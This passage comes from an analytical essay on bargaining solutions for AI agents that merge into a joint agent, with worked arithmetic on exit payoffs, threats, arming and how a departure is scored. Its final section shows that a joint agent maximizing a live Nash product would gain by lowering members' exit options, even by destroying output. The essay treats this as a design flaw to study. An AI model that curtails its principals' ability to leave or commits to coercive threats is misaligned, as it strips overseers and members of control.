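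Engwerda and Douven (2007), in *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution*, derived the exact condition under which a small rise in one party's disagreement payoff benefits no one else under the Nash solution. The working-paper version also shows that at least one party always loses. So when a member improves its exit payoff, at least one other member loses, though not necessarily all of them.

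To limit these side effects, Bossert required that when bargaining power moves from one party to another, the recipient doesn't lose, the giver doesn't gain, and no bystander gains more than the recipient or loses more than the giver. With three or more parties, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this requirement together with continuity, weak efficiency and the condition that no party ends up below its disagreement payoff. Under it, a rise in one party's disagreement payoff lowers every other party's payoff by the same amount. If three members share 120 units and A's exit payoff rises from 0 to 30, A's share rises from 40 to 60, and B and C each lose 10 (own arithmetic).

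The drawback is that someone has to compare the members' utilities, which the Nash solution doesn't require. Bossert defends such comparisons by arguing that arbitrators make them all the time, but members with very different goals may be unable to agree on a common unit.

### Bluffing and building

The easiest way for a member to increase its share is to overstate its exit payoff. In the running example, exit payoffs of 20 for A and 10 for B give A 55 and B 45. If A claims that its exit payoff is 40 and B believes it, A gets 65 and B gets 35, so A gains half a unit for each unit it overstates. Critch warned about overstated exit payoffs in 2017.

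If B also overstates its exit payoff, the two lies can cancel out. When both overstate by 20, the division is 55 and 45 again. When both overstate by 40, A claims 60 and B claims 50, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both claims. If neither backs down, the merger fails and the members lose the 70 units it would have created (own arithmetic).

A real increase in a member's exit payoff is harder to dispute, but building it up uses resources. Suppose each member can spend 10 units before the merger to raise its own exit payoff by 15, and any spending is deducted from the 100 units they would otherwise share. The results are as follows (own arithmetic).

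| | B does not spend | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A does not spend | 55, 45 | 42.5, 47.5 |
| A spends | 57.5, 32.5 | 45, 35 |

A is 2.5 units better off if it spends, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both spend, and each ends up 10 units worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves both worse off. The merger still goes ahead, but the members have wasted 20 units on exits they never use.

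Treating exit payoffs as floors changes which members have a reason to invest in raising them. If deadlock gives members nothing and the exit payoff is only a floor, A gets 50 whether it could get 20 or 35 by leaving, so spending 10 units to raise its exit payoff from 20 to 35 would be a waste even for A. A member whose exit payoff is already above 50 has a stronger reason to invest than before, because each further unit raises its share by a full unit. Similarly, if A lies about its exit payoff, claiming 40 gains it nothing, but claiming 60 gets it 60 units if B believes the claim.

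With a fixed baseline, lying about an exit payoff or building reserves helps a member only until the members record the numbers. A lie that succeeds then lasts for as long as the agent runs. With a live baseline, the agent may discover the lie at its next estimate, but real reserves still count at every decision. Members would then have a reason to keep adding to their reserves after the merger, and to withhold resources that the joint agent could put to better use.

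### Threats against another member's exit

A member can also gain by lowering another member's exit payoff, as B did earlier by committing to obstruct A if A left. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, worked out which threats the parties would choose.

Carrying out a threat usually lowers the payoff of the party that makes it as well as the other party's, and the resulting payoffs are the disagreement payoffs. A good threat therefore lowers the other party's payoff a lot and its maker's only a little. Each party chooses the threat that gives it the best final agreement, taking the other's threat as given. When neither can do better by changing its threat, the resulting pair of disagreement payoffs is the threat point, which the parties use as the starting point for bargaining.

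Nash's 1950 version, written for RAND, describes two ways to derive the solution, from a model of the negotiation and from axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out the two axioms about threats. Under the first, taking away some of a party's threats cannot improve its result. Under the second, it is possible to limit both parties to a single threat each without improving a given party's result. Combined with versions of the original axioms, these two axioms lead to the same agreement as the negotiation model.

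Treutlein studies whether agents too far apart to interact could still gain by cooperating, because their decisions are correlated. He considered using the threat point as the baseline for such cooperation, but found that it can leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

In Treutlein's example, two players would get 3 each if both did what was best for themselves. They could get 4 each by cooperating, and the Nash solution gives them that when (3, 3) is the baseline. But the second player also has an action that would leave the first with −3 at best and itself with 2. If it commits to that action in case of disagreement, the threat point becomes (−3, 2). Compared with ordinary non-cooperation, carrying out the threat would leave the second player 1 unit worse off and the first player 6 units worse off. The Nash solution then gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75 (own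 arithmetic; Treutlein prints 5.5 and 2.75, which are the surpluses over the threat point). The first player gains a lot compared with −3, but gets less than the 3 it would have got if neither player had tried to cooperate or threaten.

A positive surplus shows only that a member does better than its baseline, which may be very low if it includes threats. If members recorded a threat point at the merger, they would build the threat into the joint agent's objective, where it would continue to disadvantage the victim long after the danger had passed.

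Treutlein raises two objections to using the threat point. First, it assumes that the parties can commit to actions they would not want to carry out, which humans often cannot do credibly. Second, if a rational agent should refuse to give in to coercion, it should also refuse to measure its gains relative to the coerced outcome. But to refuse, the agent has to know which outcome is uncoerced, and Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on the choice of default.

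Some AI systems may be able to make the commitments that humans can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AI agents that bargain over a contested resource, such as computing power or the specification for a successor they train jointly. Each agent reports its demand and a policy for which outside option it will take if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The agents divide the resource according to their demands if these are compatible, but if they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its policy.

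Each agent can commit in advance to limits on how it will bargain. For example, it might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it would commit to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree. An agent may also close the channel that would show it the other's commitments. If the other agent knows that its commitment won't be seen, it has less reason to commit to a high demand. This is risky because the other agent may be trying the same thing.

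In DiGiovanni's model, what an agent would get without a deal depends on policies that both agents choose to influence the negotiation. The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so it covers threats but not bluffing about what an agent could get alone. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium or any standard bargaining solution, and incompatible commitments could lead them into the conflict they threatened.

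### How the choice of rule affects arming

In Nash's model, a party loses nothing by making a threat unless it carries the threat out, but preparing a real threat uses up resources immediately. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, modeled parties who spend resources on their threats before they bargain, and asked which division rule leads to the least waste.

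Two parties both claim some land of size T₀. Each also has secure land Tᵢ and an amount Rᵢ of human capital, which it can turn into guns Gᵢ or labor. Labor and land together produce "butter", which the parties want, and extra land adds less butter the more land a party already has. The parties first choose how many guns to make, and they cannot undo this choice or sign an enforceable agreement to limit arms. "Guns" can stand for any preparation for a dispute that uses up resources, including spending on lawyers.

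If the parties fought, one would win all the contested land, and party i's probability pᵢ of winning would rise with its own guns and fall with the other's. Its threat payoff is therefore what it could expect from fighting:

Uᵢ = pᵢF(Tᵢ + T₀, Rᵢ − Gᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)F(Tᵢ, Rᵢ − Gᵢ),

where F is the amount of butter it produces from its land and labor. Because extra land is worth less and less, both parties would rather have a certain share of the land than a gamble on all of it, so they have something to gain by settling. The smallest share that a party would accept is the one that gives it exactly Uᵢ. Its ideal payoff Wᵢ is what it would get if the other party received only its own smallest acceptable share.

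The parties then divide the land by a rule they both knew when they armed. If Vᵢ is party i's payoff from the settlement, the three rules are:

- splitting the surplus: V₁ − U₁ = V₂ − U₂, which is the egalitarian solution;
- equal sacrifice: W₁ − V₁ = W₂ − V₂, so both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount;
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: both get the same fraction of the distance from Uᵢ to Wᵢ.

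Anbarci and colleagues proved that identical parties produce the most guns if they split the surplus and the fewest if they use equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under any of the rules, so its payoff varies between rules only with the labor it gives up for guns. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice, worse off under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and worst off under splitting the surplus.

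The reason is how strongly each rule responds to guns. As a simplified case, suppose butter is the square root of land, neither party has any secure land, and we ignore the cost of guns. With equal chances of winning, every rule divides the land in half. If party 1 arms until its chance of winning is 60%, the threat payoffs become 0.6 and 0.4, and the ideal payoffs become 0.917 and 0.8. These figures and the table are our own calculations.

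| Rule | Party 1's share of the land |
|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 58.2% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60.7% |
| Nash | 60.9% |
| Splitting the surplus | 64.0% |

Splitting the surplus counts the whole gap of 0.2 between the threat payoffs, while equal sacrifice counts only the gap of 0.117 between the ideal payoffs. When party 2's position weakens, the most land party 1 could claim increases, but party 1 would already have most of the land at that point and would gain little from more. So guns are worth less under equal sacrifice, and the parties buy fewer of them. If extra land were always worth the same, as in the spending example above, the frontier would be straight, all four rules would give the same division, and changing the rule would not reduce arming.

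In the proof, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's response is a weighted average of the other two rules' responses. The weight on equal sacrifice is the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction, so the rule's incentives become more like those of equal sacrifice as the parties obtain more of the possible surplus.

Anbarci and colleagues did not prove where the Nash solution belongs in the ranking, because its mathematics made comparison difficult. They only simulated it, and found that it resembled Kalai-Smorodinsky more than either of the other rules. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, later solved the Nash case in a related model, in which two countries trade if they settle and cannot trade if they fight. With identical countries and small gains from trade, Nash falls between equal sacrifice and splitting the surplus. For a case in which trade makes the same resources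 produce about 41% more, and each country starts with 100 units, the model gives these results (own arithmetic):

| | Units spent on arms by each country | Each country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |
| Nash | 37 | 90 |
| Splitting the surplus | 41 | 83 |
| War | 50 | 50 |

Even under the best of these rules, almost a third of the resources go to arms that nobody uses. When the gains from trade are larger, the countries don't arm at all under equal sacrifice, because each one's ideal payoff comes from sharing the resource and trading, and no longer depends on what would happen in a war. Under Nash, they always arm to some extent. For some of these larger gains, splitting the surplus can also support a peace without arms, and it then does better than Nash.

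These rankings have limits that matter for a merger. In numerical tests with unequal parties, Anbarci and colleagues never found splitting the surplus or Kalai-Smorodinsky to be best for both, and they found that no rule may be best for both if the differences are substantial. An AI developer with a large lead and a much weaker rival may well differ that much. Equal sacrifice also requires comparing utilities between parties, which is easy when both want butter but runs into the same problem as the egalitarian solution when they want different things.

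Before anyone has armed, identical parties all prefer the bargaining rule that rewards arms least. Once they have armed, a different rule can help one party only by hurting the other, so a well-armed member would argue for a rule that gives its arms more weight. Members who want to avoid wasteful arming would therefore have to agree on the rule before they start preparing for the negotiation.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that war can become attractive when countries bargain repeatedly and cannot commit to future divisions, even though it never is in their one-period model. Such countries have to arm again for the next negotiation, whereas winning a war might remove the rival for good. Members of a joint agent with a live baseline would likewise have a reason to keep arming as long as they control their own resources.

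## What score the joint agent gives a member's departure

So far we have looked at the members' reasons to raise or lower exit payoffs. Whether the joint agent has reasons of its own depends on how its objective values a departure. A short argument suggests that it gives departure the lowest possible score:

1. The objective counts each member's surplus over its exit payoff.
2. A member that leaves gets its exit payoff, so its surplus is zero.
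3. If any surplus is zero, the Nash product is zero, and no permitted outcome scores lower.
4. So departure scores as the worst permitted outcome.

In the running example, A and B share 100 units and could get 20 and 10 by leaving. Staying merged at 55 and 45 scores 35 × 35 = 1,225. A breakup that pays 20 and 10 scores 0 × 0 = 0. (Figures in this section are own arithmetic unless the text names a source.)

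Both members prefer the deal, which gives A 55 and B 45, to the breakup, which gives them 20 and 10, so any sensible objective would rank the breakup lower. Other outcomes also score zero. If A got 90 and B got 10, the product would be zero because B would gain nothing from the merger. The agent would be indifferent between that division and a breakup, even though A would get 70 units more from the division and B would get the same from both.

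For Kalai-Smorodinsky, we need a way to score outcomes that give the members unequal fractions of their greatest possible surpluses. The natural choice is the smallest fraction any member gets. Staying at 55 and 45 then scores 1/2, while the breakup and the division of 90 and 10 both score zero.

Premise 1 depends on which payoffs the designers subtract. If they subtract deadlock payoffs of zero instead of exit payoffs, the best division is 50 and 50, which scores 2,500. A departure that gives the members 20 and 10 then scores 200, which is low but above the minimum.

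### When leaving pays more than the baseline

Premise 2 can fail if the baseline is fixed. Suppose that some years after the merger, A could get 80 by leaving and B could get 30, while together they still have 100 units. The agent still subtracts the original 20 and 10, so it scores a breakup at 60 × 20 = 1,200. Staying together scores 1,225, so the agent prefers to keep the members together even though they would have 110 units in total if they separated.

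If B could get 40 by leaving, a breakup would score 60 × 30 = 1,800. The agent would then prefer the breakup, even though B would get 5 units less.

This is because changes in the Nash product depend on proportional changes in each member's surplus. Moving from 55 and 45 to 80 and 40 multiplies A's surplus by 1.71 and B's by 0.86, which multiplies the score by 1.47. Moving to 80 and 30 instead multiplies A's surplus by 1.71 but B's by 0.57, which multiplies the score by 0.98.

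So departure scores zero only when the members' actual exit payoffs equal the numbers the agent subtracts. A live baseline makes them equal if the agent estimates the exit payoffs correctly. With exit payoffs of 80 and 30, no division of 100 units would give both members at least what they could get by leaving. Departure still scores zero under a live baseline, but it is now the only permitted outcome and therefore the best available.

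### Payoffs below the baseline

Premise 3 holds only if the agent excludes outcomes that leave a member below its baseline. If both members fall 10 units below their baselines, the Nash product is (−10) × (−10) = +100, which is higher than the score of 0 for a breakup that leaves both at their baselines.

In the case above, with a live baseline of 80 and 30, dividing the 100 units into 75 and 25 leaves each member 5 short of its exit payoff but scores +25. An agent that applied the formula without restrictions would therefore keep both members in a merger that makes them worse off.

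The Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction has the same problem. A's ideal payoff would be 70, because B could get 30 by leaving. A's greatest possible surplus would then be 70 − 80 = −10. A's surplus at 75 is −5, so A's fraction is −5 divided by −10, or 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for B. The formula would give this merger the same score as the original one, in which both members gained 35 units.

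The standard definition of the Nash solution prevents this by excluding negative surpluses. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains*, for example, defines it as the outcome with the largest product of surpluses among those where no party gets less than its disagreement payoff. This is enough for a single negotiation, because the parties can always fall back on the disagreement point. But an agent that runs for years may face a situation where no outcome meets this condition. Suppose the baseline is fixed at 20 and 10, and a disaster leaves the members with 25 units to share and nothing outside the merger. Every division now puts someone below the baseline. The restricted formula doesn't rank these divisions, or even rank 15 and 10 above destroying everything, so the designers would have to add a rule for such cases.

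### A 10% risk of breakup

A score of zero doesn't measure how much worse a breakup is than staying. If the agent used the square root of the Nash product, staying would score 35 and breakup 0. With the logarithm, staying would score about 7.1 and breakup minus infinity. The product, its square root and its logarithm all rank outcomes in the same order, so the agent would make the same choice with any of them if it knew the outcome of each option. When outcomes are uncertain, its choice can depend on which formula it uses.

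Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of giving the members 55 and 45, and a 10% chance of a breakup that gives them 20 and 10. To score the plan, the agent could average the products of the members' surpluses in the two outcomes, multiply the members' average surpluses, or average the logarithms of the products. The last column below shows how much of the members' combined surplus of 70 the agent would give up, split equally between them, to remove the risk.

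| Method | Score of the plan | Units the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 0.9 × 1,225 = 1,102.5 | 3.6 |
| Product of expected surpluses | 31.5 × 31.5 = 992.25 | 7 |
| Expected logarithm | minus infinity | anything less than 70 |

The risk reduces the members' expected total surplus by 7 units, or 10% of 70. An agent that maximizes the expected product would give up only about half of that to avoid the risk. It can even take risks that every member opposes. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of raising each member's surplus to 50 and a 50% chance of causing a breakup. Each member's expected surplus would be 25, so each would prefer to keep its current 35. But the agent would go ahead, because the expected product is half of 2,500, or 1,250, which is more than the current product of 1,225.

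The expected logarithm makes the agent too cautious. Suppose another project would raise each surplus from 35 to 60 but carries a 1% risk of breakup. Both members would want it, because each would expect a surplus of 59.4. The agent would refuse, because any chance of breakup gives a score of minus infinity. If every available plan carried some risk of breakup, they would all have that score, and the agent could not choose between a 1% risk and a 99% risk.

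Multiplying the expected surpluses avoids both mistakes. A plan that gives every member a higher positive expected surplus also gets a higher score. But the agent would no longer be maximizing the expected value of any utility function, because an agent that did so would never value a gamble above its best possible outcome. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between a division of 90 and 10 and a division of 20 and 80. Each member expects a surplus of 35, so the coin toss scores 1,225, although each division scores zero.

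An agent that applies the formula at every decision would score the winning division at zero after the coin lands, so it would prefer to toss again or return to 55 and 45. To make it carry out the result, its designers would have to commit it to the plan it chose before the toss.

Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, ranks uncertain prospects based on the product of people's expected utilities. The simplest version sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to zero and then multiplies their expected utilities. Sprumont keeps the principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers, but doesn't require society to maximize expected utility.

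Sprumont has a strong reason for giving up that requirement. When people differ in both beliefs and tastes, respecting their unanimous preferences usually conflicts with maximizing expected utility. He cites Mongin's result that any rule which does both will, in most cases, adopt one person's preferences.

Some writers on AI also doubt that a merged agent should maximize expected utility. *Coalitional agency*, a forum post that treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with each other, draws on Scott Garrabrant's argument that the results of bargaining need not satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. (This axiom is different from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.) The post presents its ideas as speculative and leaves open what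 should replace the axiom.

### When one of three members leaves

When a joint agent has three or more members, one can leave while the others stay. Treutlein notes that in the basic bargaining model, either everyone agrees or cooperation fails completely, so the agent's designers would have to decide how to score a partial exit.

Suppose A, B and C each have a surplus of 30, so the Nash product is 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000. C then leaves, and A and B keep their surpluses. If the agent stops counting C, the product falls to 30 × 30 = 900. But if we measure surplus in units 100 times as large, each surplus is 0.3, and the product rises from 0.027 to 0.09. Whether C's departure raises or lowers the product therefore depends on the unit.

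The Nash solution's independence of units doesn't make the scores before and after a departure comparable. Changing a member's unit multiplies all scores by the same constant only if that member's surplus is a factor in all of them. Taking the geometric mean doesn't solve this, even though the cube root of 27,000 and the square root of 900 are both 30. If we measure only C's utility in a unit a hundred times smaller, C's surplus becomes 3,000 and the mean before its departure becomes about 139, so the departure appears to reduce the score by more than three quarters.

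A score based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction doesn't depend on units, but it can rise when a member leaves even if the remaining members are no better off. Before C leaves, the members share a total surplus of 90, and any one of them could get all of it if the others gained nothing. Each gets 30, so the score is 30/90, or 1/3. After C leaves, A and B share 60 and still get 30 each, so the score rises to 30/60, or 1/2. If B left too and A kept its 30, the score would be 1, the highest possible.

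The agent could instead keep C in the calculation after C leaves. C's surplus is then zero, so the product is zero whatever units surplus is measured in. But the product stays at zero whether A and B have surpluses of 30 each or 1 each, so once C had left for good, the agent would have no reason to do anything for the remaining members.

Designers could combine the two approaches by ranking outcomes first by the number of members with a positive surplus, and then by the product of those surpluses. Any outcome that gave all three members a positive surplus would then rank above losing C, and the agent would still try to help A and B after C left. But if the agent had to choose between losing B and losing C, it would compare the product of A's and C's surpluses with the product of A's and B's, and the answer would again depend on the units.

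### Choosing one outcome and ranking all of them

All these scores assume that a bargaining solution can serve as a utility function. The main objection to the argument is that a solution doesn't have to rank the outcomes it rejects, so it need not serve as one.

Many objectives would lead an agent to choose 55 and 45. One is the Nash product, and another scores that division at 1 and everything else at 0. Members who agree to the Nash solution have agreed on the best division, but not necessarily that 80 and 40 is better than 55 and 45 if a new exit makes it possible, or that a breakup is exactly as bad as a division of 90 and 10.

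Independence of irrelevant alternatives partly answers this objection, because it makes the solution's choices resemble those of an agent with a fixed ranking. Mariotti considers the axiom a plausible standard of rationality for an individual's choices but not a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator. A joint agent is partly both, since it decides as a single agent but its members chose the formula to divide their gains fairly.

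If the designers have already decided that the agent should maximize the Nash product, the axioms do less to justify it. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) points out that criticism of independence of irrelevant alternatives loses its force when a welfare function is given from outside. Maximizing any fixed function with a single best outcome automatically satisfies that axiom. Scale invariance then becomes the questionable assumption, because nothing requires a fixed function to adjust when the members' units change. The designers would have to defend the function itself, including how it scores departures.

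Kalai-Smorodinsky is further than Nash from being a utility function, because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose A gets 55 and B gets 45, and a new project becomes available that would give B 150 and A only its exit payoff of 20. B's greatest possible surplus rises from 70 to 140, so the fraction of it that B receives at 45 falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The score of the existing division halves, even if nobody wants to carry out the project. A utility function over payoffs would give 55 and 45 the same score with or without the project.

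Such a rule can still be based on a welfare ranking if the ranking applies to adjusted utilities. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, identifies exactly when a choice rule maximizes a welfare ordering over utilities normalized for each person's ability. The Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction is a similar adjustment, so a joint agent's score for staying can change when its options change, even if the members' payoffs do not.

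### What the Nash product measures

In one theory, the Nash product ranks all outcomes. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, proved that only the Nash function satisfies several criteria of rationality they set out for a social welfare function. (This is a different Nakamura.) They assume that society has an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone, and measure gains from there. According to Sprumont, their function scores a lottery by multiplying people's expected gains over this common worst outcome.

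In that theory, the zero at the bottom of the scale is an assumption, and it applies to a breakup only if breaking up is among the worst outcomes for every member. In the running example it isn't, because a joint agent could leave A with nothing, 20 units less than A would get by leaving. Measured from a state where both members have nothing, breakup would score 20 × 10 = 200. Designers who want to rely on the 1979 result should therefore measure gains from a real worst case, unless they have already ruled out every outcome below the exit payoffs.

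Sprumont drops the requirement that the worst outcome be the same for everyone. His ranking also has the advantage of not depending on anyone's best outcome. In his example, one patient has disease A and another has disease B, and a policy could produce a good or an excellent treatment for either. If we scale each patient's utility from 0 to 1 and add the results, a good treatment for A alone is as valuable as a good one for B alone. But if an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes patient B's best outcome. Its score rises from 1/2 to 1, so the sum now favours treating B. The Nash ranking ranks the two policies equally in both cases.

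However, it does so because each policy leaves one patient at zero. Treating neither patient also gives a product of zero, so it ties with treating one of them in the Nash ranking. The same problem arose earlier with a joint agent that keeps a departed member in its calculation.

Mariotti gives a different defence of the product, based on fairness. Suppose the members' utilities happen to be on a common scale, although nobody knows it. An outcome seems unfair if both members would gain more from another feasible outcome with their gains swapped. In his example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives gains of about 0.78 and 0.69, although 0.725 and 0.80 are available. Swapping the second pair gives 0.80 and 0.725, which is more for both members. The Nash solution is never unfair in this way, because it picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, and swapping gains doesn't change their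 product. Mariotti proved that no other scale-invariant solution avoids this unfairness in every bargaining problem.

This gives members a reason to choose the Nash solution, but it does not justify every comparison based on the product. Suppose leaving gives the two members payoffs of 80 and 40. With a fixed baseline of 20 and 10, their surpluses are 60 and 30. If staying gives each a surplus of 35, leaving is better for one member and worse for the other, even if we swap the 60 and the 30. The fairness test therefore doesn't settle whether they should separate, although the product is clearly higher if they do (1,800 against 1,225).

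Another interpretation connects the product to the risks that members would take. Grant and Kajii's *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* discusses a 1992 reformulation by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, which describes each party by its preferences over lotteries among the possible agreements and a disagreement outcome. A party can object to an agreement by demanding one it prefers and accepting some risk that the talks will fail. The objection fails if the other party would rather run the same risk by insisting on the original agreement than give in. An agreement is a Nash solution if every such objection to it fails.

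Suppose A and B are considering a split of 55 for A and 45 for B, and A demands 69, which would leave B with 31. A's surplus would rise from 35 to 49, so A would accept up to a 2/7 (about 29%) risk of breakdown. If B gave in, its surplus would fall from 35 to 21, so B would accept up to a 40% risk to keep its 45. B can therefore resist any such demand that A would be willing to make. If they had started from 69 and 31 instead, B could have successfully objected by demanding 45 and accepting a 35% risk of breakdown. A would not accept that much risk to keep its 69.

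When both parties maximize expected utility, the agreement with the largest Nash product is the one that survives every objection a party could make at the risk of disagreement. In this interpretation, the utility of disagreement is set to zero for convenience. The Nash product doesn't measure how bad a breakup is or determine how much a joint agent should do to prevent one.

Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, also derives the product without assuming that anyone wants to maximize it. Each party decides once, maximizing its own expected utility given its beliefs about what the other will do, and three conditions on those beliefs lead to the Nash solution. Suppose, for example, that A believes B's chance of accepting a demand is proportional to the surplus it leaves B. A demand for 55 would give A a surplus of 35 with probability 35/70,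 for an expected gain of 17.5, and no other demand has a higher one. B's surplus appears in A's calculation only because it affects whether B accepts, and the zero for failure means only that A gains nothing. A joint agent that adopts the product as its goal uses the same formula for a different purpose.

### A weighted sum with the same best outcome

We can also build an objective that chooses the Nash solution at the merger but treats departure quite differently. Let s_A and s_B be the members' surpluses under the Nash solution, and let t_A and t_B be their surpluses in any other feasible outcome. Consider a lottery that gives the other outcome with a small probability ε and the Nash outcome otherwise. For small ε, it changes the product of expected surpluses by approximately

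ε × [s_B(t_A − s_A) + s_A(t_B − s_B)].

This can't be positive, because the Nash outcome already has the largest product. Dividing by ε × s_A × s_B and rearranging gives

t_A/s_A + t_B/s_B ≤ 2.

The Nash outcome itself scores s_A/s_A + s_B/s_B = 2, which is the limit, so it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' surpluses. Each member's weight is one divided by that member's surplus under the Nash solution. In the running example, both weights are 1/35. With n members, the limit is n instead of 2.

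The weighted sum and the Nash product respond almost identically to small changes around the agreed division. They differ for larger changes because the sum adds the members' proportional gains and losses, while the product multiplies them. The table below compares their scores for a breakup, using the original baseline of 20 and 10 throughout. The Kalai-Smorodinsky column uses each member's greatest possible surplus at the merger, which is 70.

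| Outcome (A, B) | Nash product | Smallest Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay merged (55, 45) | 1,225 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Break up (20, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break up (80, 30) | 1,200 | 0.29 | 2.29 |
| Break up (80, 40) | 1,800 | 0.43 | 2.57 |

All three objectives score staying merged above the original exit payoffs. When the exit payoffs rise to 80 and 30, only the weighted sum is higher for a breakup. At 80 and 40, the Nash product is also higher for a breakup, but Kalai-Smorodinsky still ranks staying first because B's fraction would fall from 0.50 to 0.43. So agents that would choose the same merger terms can disagree about when the merger should end.

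The weights in this example are equal, so the sum is higher after any exit that raises the members' combined payoff above 100. This includes a breakup that gives A 101 and B nothing, even though B would lose 45 units and end up below its original baseline. To protect B, the designers would have to add a participation constraint or another minimum payoff.

Treutlein raises a similar concern about normalizing the parties' utility functions, for example to give them equal variance, and then maximizing their sum. This can leave a party worse off than with no deal, so he recommends choosing the compromise directly with a bargaining solution. Weights derived from the Nash solution avoid this problem at the merger because they come from a division that benefits both members, but they don't protect either member from it once the members' opportunities have changed.

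A weighted sum has an advantage when outcomes are uncertain. Harsanyi's theorem, which Treutlein cites in support of this approach, shows that if the members agree on the probabilities, an agent that maximizes expected utility and respects their unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. In the example with a 10% risk of breakup, the weighted sum falls from 2 to 1.8, and the agent would give up 7 units to remove the risk, which is exactly what the members lose from it on average. The agent would also reject the coin-toss project that both members opposed and accept the project with a 1% risk that both wanted.

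But the weighted sum may not determine how to divide the gains. On a curved frontier, it can identify a single outcome. In the earlier example, where a risk-neutral and a risk-averse member share a pie, the Nash payoffs of 0.667 and 0.577 give weights of 1.5 and 1.73, and no other division has as high a weighted sum. On the straight frontier of the running example, equal weights leave the earlier ties, and a slightly higher weight for A would make the agent give A everything.

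One proposal for AI mergers is to choose the weights at random, with probabilities the parties agree on in advance. In the running example, the members could require that each gets at least its exit payoff, then toss a coin to decide whose weight is slightly higher. A and B would get either 90 and 10 or 20 and 80, which averages to 55 for A and 45 for B. But after the toss, the loser would get no more from the merger than from leaving.

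## Whether the joint agent gains by making exit worse

With a live baseline, a breakup scores zero whatever the members' exit payoffs are, so the joint agent cannot change that score by making exit worse. It can change the score for staying together, because lower exit payoffs make the members' surpluses larger. (Figures in this section are own arithmetic unless the text names a source.)

We assume the agent plans ahead and scores each plan using the exit payoffs the members would have after the agent carried it out. An agent that scored plans using current exit payoffs would behave differently, and we explain why below in the comparison with reward tampering.

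### Why a lower exit payoff counts as a gain

If e_A and e_B are the exit payoffs, the live Nash product is

N = (u_A − e_A)(u_B − e_B).

The agent can make A's surplus one unit larger by giving A one more unit or by cutting A's exit payoff by one unit. The derivatives are the same size:

∂N/∂u_A = u_B − e_B,

∂N/∂e_A = −(u_B − e_B).

In the running example B's surplus is 35, so either change adds about 35 to the score per unit.

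These derivatives hold the division fixed, but the agent would divide the 100 units again after an exit payoff changed. For small changes this makes almost no difference, because the agent has already chosen the division with the largest product, and near a maximum a slight shift in the division barely changes the product. Economists call this the envelope theorem. If A's exit payoff falls from 20 to 19, the old division of 55 and 45 gives a product of 36 × 35 = 1,260. The best new division, 54.5 and 45.5, gives 1,260.25, only 0.25 more.

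When the members share 100 units, the best possible score is ((100 − e_A − e_B)/2)². Its derivative with respect to e_A is −(100 − e_A − e_B)/2, or −35 when the exit payoffs are 20 and 10, so the score rises as e_A falls.

Now suppose the agent cuts A's exit payoff from 20 to 0. The old division would score 55 × 35 = 1,925. The best division is now 45 for A and 55 for B, which gives each a surplus of 45 and scores 2,025. The score has risen by 65% from the original 1,225, but the members still have 100 units in total, and 10 of them have moved from A to B.

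The cut raises the score on any frontier. The old division is still available afterward and gives A a larger surplus, so it scores more than before as long as B's surplus is positive. The best division scores at least that much.

Cutting a member's exit payoff can raise the score without changing what either member receives. Suppose the frontier consists of straight lines joining (0, 1), (0.8, 0.5) and (1, 0), and the exit payoffs are 0.4 for A and zero for B. The agent chooses (0.8, 0.5), which scores (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.2. If it cuts A's exit payoff to zero, it still chooses (0.8, 0.5), but the score doubles to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

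With three or more members, the derivative of the Nash product with respect to one member's exit payoff is minus the product of the other members' surpluses. Cutting a member's exit payoff by one unit raises the Nash product by 10% if that member's surplus is 10, but by only 2% if it is 50. The agent therefore gains most by lowering the exit payoff of the member that benefits least from the merger, which is also the member closest to leaving.

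### What the agent would give up

The agent would also destroy output to make exit worse. The table shows what happens if cutting A's exit payoff from 20 to 0 uses up some of the 100 units.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 55 | 45 | 1,225 |
| Cut, no output destroyed | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |
| Cut, 10 units destroyed | 40 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Cut, 20 units destroyed | 35 | 45 | 1,225 |

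The agent would give up as much as 20 units to cut the exit payoff by 20 units. On a straight frontier, each unit cut is worth one unit to the agent, from the first to the last.

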